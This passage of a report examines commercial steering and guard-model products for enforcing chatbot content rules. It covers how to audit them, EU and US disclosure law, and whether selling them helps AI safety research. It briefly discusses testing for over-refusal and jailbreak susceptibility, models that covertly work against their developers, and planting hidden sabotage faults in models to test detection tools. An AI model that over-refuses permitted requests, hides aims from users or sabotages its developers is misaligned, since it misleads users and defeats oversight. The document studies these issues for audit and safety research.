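CTGT's Y Combinator directory entry advertises "defensible audit trails" but doesn't describe what they record. A log might show that the software selected a rule, classified a reply as breaking it, or blocked the reply, but none of these shows that the rule decided the outcome. LPG, the guard model that cites the position of the violated rule, usually cited it correctly, but its verdict rarely changed when researchers replaced that rule with a permissive one.

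Logs of conditional steering have a similar weakness. Suppose a log entry records that the similarity was 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5, and that the software added the refusal vector. This is good evidence that steering took place, but the model might have refused without steering.

The bank can test whether the vector caused a refusal by running the same input again, with and without the vector. Because software usually picks tokens at random, one run of each isn't enough. Suppose the model refuses in 83 of 100 runs with the vector and 19 of 100 without it. At most 19 of the 83 refusals would have happened anyway, so the vector accounts for at least 64 of them, or 77%. The bank can then say that the vector probably caused the original refusal, which a log entry alone can't show.

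To make such reruns possible, the log has to contain:

- the exact version of the model, and the settings for picking tokens
- the whole input, including the system prompt, earlier messages and any customer record that the software supplied
- the hash of the vector, its layers and its strength
- the score and threshold of the condition
- the reply before and after any filter changed it.

This log would contain a lot of customers' personal data, so the bank couldn't keep it indefinitely, but it could keep the vectors and settings for much longer.

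A buyer can test a vendor's claim by asking the vendor to choose a refusal from last month, reproduce it, and show what the assistant says when the rule is off.

### A workable audit

An audit of the whole system needs many questions, including some that the vendor hasn't seen. The basic method is the paired run: the auditor asks the assistant each question twice, once with steering and once without, and keeps everything else the same. On forbidden questions, the difference between the two sets of answers shows how much the steering vector contributes beyond the model's existing behavior and the system prompt.

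The same method measures over-refusal on permitted questions. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 permitted questions, and the assistant refuses 24 with steering and 10 without it, including five that it refuses both ways. It therefore refuses 19 questions only with steering and five only without it. If steering made no difference, these 24 questions would tend to split evenly. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 5 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so steering almost certainly increased over-refusal.

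Next, the auditor changes the rule. If a guard model accepts a written policy, the auditor can simply replace "may not discuss competitors" with "may discuss competitors" and see whether the verdicts change. A steering vector has no text to edit, but if the vendor's software builds its controls from an uploaded document, the bank can upload a version that permits what the original prohibits. If the assistant behaves the same way afterwards, the document isn't controlling it.

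The last part is a set of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, because steering for an innocent purpose can make a model easier to attack. The bank should repeat this test after every change to the model or the steering. Even if the assistant answers none of 300 harmful requests, its true rate of answering them could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would answer none of the 300 about one time in 20.

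| Test | Bank that runs its own model | Outsider who can only chat with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | Yes | No |
| Changed rule | Yes, if the vendor's software accepts a test policy | No |
| Permitted questions | Yes | Yes, but without knowing what caused the refusals |
| Harmful requests | Yes | Yes, if the terms of use allow it, but with no unsteered model to compare |

An outsider may not need the weights to run the first two tests. The bank could keep the vector on its own servers and give an auditor an account that can switch each control on or off and enter a test policy. The auditor should also ask some questions through ordinary customer accounts, in case the test account behaves differently.

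If a bank says which open-weight model its assistant uses, a researcher can download the original model and compare it with the assistant without the bank's help. The comparison would reveal differences, but not whether a steering vector, a system prompt or a filter caused them.

### European disclosure duties

EU law will soon give outsiders some access to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold for this strictest tier of the DSA is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

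The new duties start in January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses, including those to elections and media pluralism, and undergo independent audits. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study those risks, and other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI must also publish an archive of the advertisements it carries, which would reveal paid promotion but not an unpaid rule to avoid mentioning a rival.

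The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the ordinary chat function, which often answers without searching. They also see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess even without a separate designation. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the Commission has said that the DSA could also cover large AI models if a company builds them into a service that is already designated.

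Two other articles of the DSA cover restrictions on information that users provide. Article 14 requires intermediaries to state in their terms how they restrict it, including what tools they use to moderate it. Article 17 requires hosting services to give a user reasons when they restrict it for being illegal or breaking their terms. Both articles suit posts on a social network much better than a chatbot's replies, because a content rule restricts what the model writes. A lawyer might argue that a prompt is also information from a user, and that refusing it is a restriction, but this argument would be hard to extend to a reply that answers the prompt and silently leaves something out.

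A bank's assistant is far below the threshold for the strictest tier. It may not count as an intermediary service, since it mostly passes on the bank's own information.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The original timetable applies this duty from 2 August 2026. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on those models information about their capabilities and limits. A notice that a chatbot is an AI doesn't list the subjects it avoids, and the developer's documentation wouldn't normally describe a steering vector that a bank or its vendor adds later.

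### What American agencies can ask of vendors

The US government has set more specific disclosure terms for its own purchases. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", so a vendor can comply by making such judgements visible.

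Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report biased outputs. None of these has to list the operator's content rules. If an agency decides that it needs more, it may also ask about:

- system prompts
- the types of output that filters restrict
- changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the federal one, such as a US state or a foreign country
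- results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts
- controls that a vendor has added to another company's model.

The last item would matter most for a company like CTGT. The memo's examples are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. It doesn't mention steering vectors, but they also modify a model's output, so an agency could presumably ask about them. The agency would probably receive a description rather than something it could test, because the memo advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as weights.

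Any extra request an agency makes to a vendor should concern actions directly relevant to truthfulness or neutrality. A rule that slants answers about a political party is clearly relevant. A rule against naming a competing software supplier might be relevant only if it made answers misleading. The vendor gives this information to the agency, not to members of the public who may use the agency's chatbot.

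Agencies have started to apply the memo. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, made it a mandatory purchasing policy in May. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness in detecting hidden rules, because a vendor can choose test prompts that its rule doesn't affect. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

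A proposed contract clause could limit disclosure further. In June 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, revised the draft clause, which covers how contractors safeguard data in language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets among the clause's protections for contractors. A vendor might well claim that a steering vector, or the method for building it, is a trade secret.

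### Deception and undisclosed aims

Consumer-protection law covers private businesses as well as government suppliers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* traces this test to a 1983 policy statement. The test doesn't depend on the technology. If an American shop's AI assistant claims to list every way to return a faulty product but omits the free one, it might mislead customers whether the omission comes from a prompt or a steering vector.

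In July 2026, the FTC proposed to apply this law to AI systems that pursue undisclosed aims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company that steers outputs against consumers' reasonable expectations may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. The statement uses "steer" for any method of shaping outputs, including prompts and training. The company may be able to avoid deceiving consumers by disclosing its aims, but it must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

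It is unclear whether the proposal would cover commercial rules. The FTC's (2026) announcement refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives", which wouldn't naturally describe a ban on discussing competitors. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, written by lawyers for Inside Privacy, describes the proposal more broadly, as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". On that reading, a general assistant that secretly favoured its maker's products would be an obvious target, while a shop's assistant that recommends only the shop's own goods would be a weak one, since customers expect it to.

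According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies would have to disclose their aims repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, so a sentence deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough. An assistant could instead say at the start of each conversation that it discusses only the company's own products, and say so again when a question goes beyond them.

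The EFF (2026), an American digital-rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the proposal exceeds the agency's powers and violates the constitutional protection of free speech by letting the FTC judge which outputs are accurate enough. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that, apart from a few simple examples, the proposal doesn't identify which practices would break the law. A business with ordinary content rules would have the same complaint, because it couldn't tell which ones it needed to disclose.

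Comments on the FTC's proposed statement closed on 31 July 2026, and the agency doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December. A final version would still be guidance on an existing law. Neither the proposal nor the federal purchasing memo creates a general duty for private businesses to publish their commercial content rules. Withholding them is a legal risk only if it misleads people.

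The British bank is subject first to British law, which takes a similar approach. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits traders from misleading consumers by omitting material information. The bank could probably keep its ban on discussing competitors confidential, but it would have a much weaker legal defence if its assistant hid the complaints procedure from a customer who asked how to dispute a fee.

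## Whether commercial sales fund safety research or divert it

Safety researchers use many of the same methods that CTGT and Goodfire sell to businesses, including probes, steering vectors and SAEs. Selling them could pay for research that makes AI safer, or it could draw researchers away from that work. Which happens depends partly on how much the sales bring in, but most published figures are about investment.

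### Investment and sales

| Date | Company | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Goodfire | Seed round | $7 million |
| February 2025 | CTGT | Seed round | $7.2 million |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | Series A | $50 million |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | Series B, valuing it at $1.25 billion | $150 million |
| November 2026 | Goodfire | Press report of talks about a sale to OpenAI | Over $5 billion; no sale |

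Goodfire has raised $207 million in three funding rounds. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes it as a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that pursues a stated public benefit as well as profit. One of its aims was to "mitigate catastrophic risks" from AI. Anthropic invested in the second round. Strad, a technology worker who wrote about Goodfire on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the kind of interpretability Goodfire works on is "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the venture arm of the software company Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the investors in the third round.

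CTGT has raised much less. The table uses the figure that its lead investor, Gradient, gives in *Investing in CTGT* (2025), though some accounts put the round at $8 million.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including CEO Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand in the summer of 2026 how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The acquisition price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, which could mean more valuable to its shareholders or to the world.

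OpenAI's interest seems to have had little to do with content rules. Altman was particularly interested in research by Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

What investors pay for a share in a company's future doesn't show what its customers spend. Neither Goodfire nor CTGT appears to have published its revenue or what it earns from enforcing content rules.

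Goodfire seems to have earned little from self-service steering, judging by its old price list. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens on the smaller Llama model and $1.90 on the larger one. If the bank's assistant used 1,000 tokens for each of its 10,000 daily replies, the bank would have paid $19 a day on the larger model, or about $7,000 a year. Goodfire also capped each organisation at 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran the larger model at the cap all year would have paid just under $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed about 3,000 such customers to earn as much in a year as it raised in its last funding round.

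Goodfire's current platform, Silico, costs $1,000 per user per month. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says individual subscriptions don't currently make significant money. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost a customer seven figures, so they probably bring in most of the company's revenue.

Few of these projects seem to involve content rules. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists two main uses for its platform, scientific discovery and model design, which includes monitoring models in use. A content rule could fall under monitoring, as Rakuten's personal-data detector does, but the page doesn't mention such rules. Glein, Tu and Sirenko, of the investor DFJ Growth, say Goodfire has tuned models for financial services. This work is the closest match to the bank's needs, but they don't name the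 customer or say what the tuning was for.

### The argument that sales fund safety research

Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, made a general case for safety businesses in December 2023, before he co-founded the company. In a LessWrong forum post quoted by Contrary Research, he argued that companies could grow faster than non-profits by drawing on "a different pool of resources". He also expected start-ups working on short-term safety problems to end up well placed to work on long-term ones.

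Applied to content control, the argument has three premises:

1. Selling content control brings in substantial money.
2. The money pays for research that would not otherwise happen.
3. The research makes AI safer.

The prices and customer lists are weak evidence that content control brings in substantial money. It might bring in money indirectly, by persuading investors that interpretability has paying customers. This fits CTGT fairly well, since Gradient justified its investment by pointing to businesses' worries about deploying AI and said that CTGT already had enterprise customers. But CTGT is small, and most of what it has published concerns its own product. Its study of whether censorship passes from one model to another is a partial exception, because other developers could use the result.

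Goodfire's investors have given broader reasons for investing. Glein and colleagues mention a new way to detect Alzheimer's disease before they mention financial services. Goodfire raised its first $7 million before it launched Ember. Investors may therefore have paid for most of its research in the hope of future sales, and content control might be a small part of those sales.

It is also hard to tell how much of the research would have happened anyway. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously founded an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Cammarata had worked on the subject at OpenAI. Both would probably have kept doing some interpretability research without Goodfire.

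Strad argues that Goodfire can still add something because it has more money than most academic groups and non-profits, while large AI developers have other priorities and reasons to concentrate on their own models. Goodfire's work on large models supports this. In February 2026, the company described how it collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, which few university groups could afford to do.

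SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that Goodfire would spend its latest funding round on its platform as well as research, but doesn't say how the company would divide the money.

Whether the research helps with safety depends on the project. Critics of the AI industry call it "safetywashing" when ordinary product work is presented as safety work, but the same result can be useful for both. For example, Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* describes probes that detect when a reasoning model has settled on its answer but keeps writing out reasoning. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, which would save a business money. The finding would also interest safety researchers because it shows that written reasoning can be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

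Goodfire's method for checking training data has a more direct use in safety. The software runs the data through a model whose features researchers have already interpreted, looks for active concepts that the developer did not mean to teach, and traces them to particular examples. Suppose the bank wants to train its assistant to be polite, and a feature for flattery is active on many of the examples. The bank could remove those examples before the assistant learned to praise customers' bad financial decisions. Because nobody has to list flattery as a risk beforehand, the method can find problems that an ordinary detector would miss.

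According to Balsam, Goodfire has repeated this work on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model with public weights, so the work isn't limited to small research models. It also has side effects. Filtering the data and changing the training reward had roughly the same benefits and did roughly the same unintended damage.

Much of Goodfire's other work is further from AI safety. The two partnerships it announced on its blog in the second half of 2025 were in materials science and genomic medicine. A better test for Alzheimer's disease would be valuable but would do little to show whether a language model is deceiving its developer. Methods developed on biological models could still work on language models.

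### The argument that sales divert safety research

The opposing argument has five premises:

1. Few people have the skills to do this research.
2. Customers mostly pay for cheap detection of problems they can already name.
3. Safety requires finding problems that nobody has named, including deliberate deception by a model.
4. Companies keep much of what they learn from customers' projects to themselves.
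5. Exaggerated sales claims make people think models are under better control than they are.

OpenAI has thousands of employees, yet it considered paying over $5 billion for the start-up Goodfire, partly because of one researcher's work. This fits the claim that researchers are scarce. Glein and colleagues praise Goodfire for hiring from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research, among others. This concentration of talent is an advantage for investors, but it harms the safety field if those people would otherwise have worked on more useful safety research.

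A simple calculation shows when a commercial project would produce more safety research than it displaces. Suppose it earns revenue R and costs C, and the company spends a share s of the surplus on safety research, which costs c per researcher-year. The project itself takes T researcher-years, and a share d of that time would otherwise have gone to safety research. The net gain in researcher-years is

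s(R − C)/c − dT.

Suppose a project earns $1 million and takes 1.5 researcher-years. At $400,000 per researcher-year, including computing, it costs $600,000 and leaves a surplus of $400,000. If the company spends half of that surplus on safety, it can pay for half a researcher-year of safety research.

| Share of project time that would otherwise go to safety (d) | Researcher-years gained | Researcher-years displaced | Net |
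|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| One-third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

The project would therefore help if its staff would otherwise have spent most of their time on unrelated work. But the formula assumes the company can hire more researchers with the surplus. If there are none to hire, the money may only raise salaries. The formula also leaves out what staff learn from the project, which could be worth more than the surplus.

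Rakuten's detector is an example of a customer paying for cheap detection of a known category. Detecting deception is harder. A developer can tell a model to lie and label the results, but the model's activations during those staged lies may not resemble its activations when it deceives people for its own reasons.

Apollo Research is now looking for that kind of behaviour at OpenAI. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. This includes checking whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether models have attempted it during internal use. A company that only built detectors for phone numbers, competitors' names and investment advice would learn little about how to make such an assessment.

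Commercial customers are one reason researchers favour practical methods, but some researchers would choose them even without any sales of content control. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and his colleagues described a shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now concentrate on practical safety problems and measure their progress on test tasks. Google also takes a practical approach in Gemini, where it runs probes to detect a known category, cyberattacks, for safety reasons.

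Some customers also want help with problems they can't name in advance. OpenAI approached Goodfire when it didn't understand why its own models had misbehaved, and this kind of problem is close to what safety work should address under the distraction argument. Strad reports that Ho has spoken of two related goals: finding problematic behaviour inside a model before it affects the output, and comparing successive versions of a model to see what changed during training and why. An AI developer might pay for either, though a bank with three content rules probably wouldn't.

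### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

Goodfire is placing interpretability researchers at OpenAI, although the companies did not merge. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would examine the company's models and safeguards. According to OpenAI's text, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Goodfire's staff will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions).

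The arrangement supports the funding argument in one respect, because it will let Goodfire's researchers study safety questions from inside OpenAI, one of the world's most advanced AI developers. If their methods work on OpenAI's models, the benefit could be much greater than that of studying a customer-service chatbot.

Outsiders may not see much of what Goodfire learns, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help for OpenAI but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

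Other assessors' published terms give the public a larger role. Apollo Research will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises independent findings for both OpenAI and the public. Its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

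Even these assessors have less access than employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Employees can point out what an assessor has missed, so these limits could hide important problems. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

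The arrangement could therefore give false assurance. OpenAI describes all four groups as independent evaluators, but a group that mainly helps the developer improve its models provides a weaker outside check than one that mainly reports to the public. Goodfire's investors also include Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, so the section on disclosing conflicts of interest in OpenAI's rules for the programme will matter more than usual.

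Sellers of content control can create false assurance more directly. A bank that believes CTGT's claim of "mathematical certainty", or relies on a detector that doesn't apply the written rule, may check its assistant less carefully than it would without the product. This harm doesn't depend on whether the seller employs safety researchers.

### Shared tools and lessons from use

Safety researchers can often use tools that a company built for sale. According to Contrary Research, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's software at an event in November 2024 to work on detecting attacks and making models forget dangerous behaviour. Goodfire now offers grants for Silico to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences.

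Cameron Berg, an early Silico user, studies whether models can detect that somebody has altered their activations. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he found that models apparently can't detect whether anyone has inserted a concept, but can accurately identify which concept it was. This suggests that asking an assistant whether anyone is steering it would be less useful for uncovering hidden steering than asking it to guess how.

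A company can also withdraw or restrict its tools. Goodfire retired Ember after about a year. Before that, it filtered out features linked to harmful content, which was a sensible protection against misuse but meant that safety researchers had to ask for access to study them. Researchers' access is more secure when a company releases its tools publicly. Goodfire published the SAEs behind Ember's two Llama models in January 2025, so researchers who downloaded them can still use them.

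The same is true of research findings. Balsam says that Goodfire has "published nearly all of our research", and its long list of papers makes this believable. But papers don't include everything a company learns. Silico relies on instructions that Goodfire's researchers wrote to guide its automated experiments. According to The Cognitive Revolution, users consider the research judgement in these instructions the biggest difference between Silico and general coding tools. Goodfire has a commercial reason to keep the instructions private.

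Products can also raise questions that researchers then answer. People who tried Ember found that a little steering did nothing and a lot produced gibberish. Balsam now thinks this happens because models seem to represent some concepts as curves. The days of the week, for example, are arranged around a circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday passes near the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day.

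If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Friday are three steps, or about 154 degrees, apart by the shorter route. The midpoint of the straight line between them is cos 77° ≈ 0.22 from the centre, while every day is at a distance of 1. Activations like that midpoint rarely occur in the model, so it may respond badly to them. Goodfire found that steering along the curve works far better. Safety researchers who use steering to test what causes a behaviour could benefit from the same technique.

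Balsam also calls using steering as a solution "cheating". He values steering as a way to prove that a mechanism affects a model's behaviour, but would prefer a model that had learned to behave correctly in the first place. Goodfire's research has therefore moved towards training and away from steering products that a business would use to enforce content rules.

### What would settle the question

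Selling content control probably has little effect on safety research. The public record doesn't show that it earns much, so it probably neither funds much research nor occupies many researchers. The stronger arguments on both sides concern Goodfire's wider business, especially its work for AI developers and scientific institutions.

Figures from the companies would help most. If Goodfire published its revenue by type of project and how its researchers divided their time, outsiders could replace the invented numbers in the formula with real ones. They would still have to estimate what the researchers would otherwise have done. They could compare the researchers' publications before and after joining Goodfire with those of former colleagues who stayed at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. People who join start-ups may differ from those who stay, so the comparison would be imperfect, but a large fall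 in safety publications would support the distraction argument.

A controlled test could show whether commercial tools help with unknown problems. Researchers could train ten models to have hidden faults, such as sabotaging certain code, and leave ten others unchanged. Several teams would then look for faults without knowing which models had them. Some teams would use tools that a company developed for customers, and others would use the best tools from non-commercial research. All teams would have the same time and computing power. If the commercial tools found more of the faults without raising more false alarms, that would be good evidence that skills from commercial work carry over to safety. If they found only faults similar to the categories customers already pay to detect, that would strengthen the argument that commercial work distracts from safety research.

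Goodfire's work at OpenAI may give an earlier indication. If a published account shows that its researchers found a serious problem OpenAI's own tests had missed, that would support the view that a commercial company can contribute to safety. The lack of such an account would be harder to interpret, because Goodfire might have found nothing, or OpenAI might have fixed the problem without telling the public.
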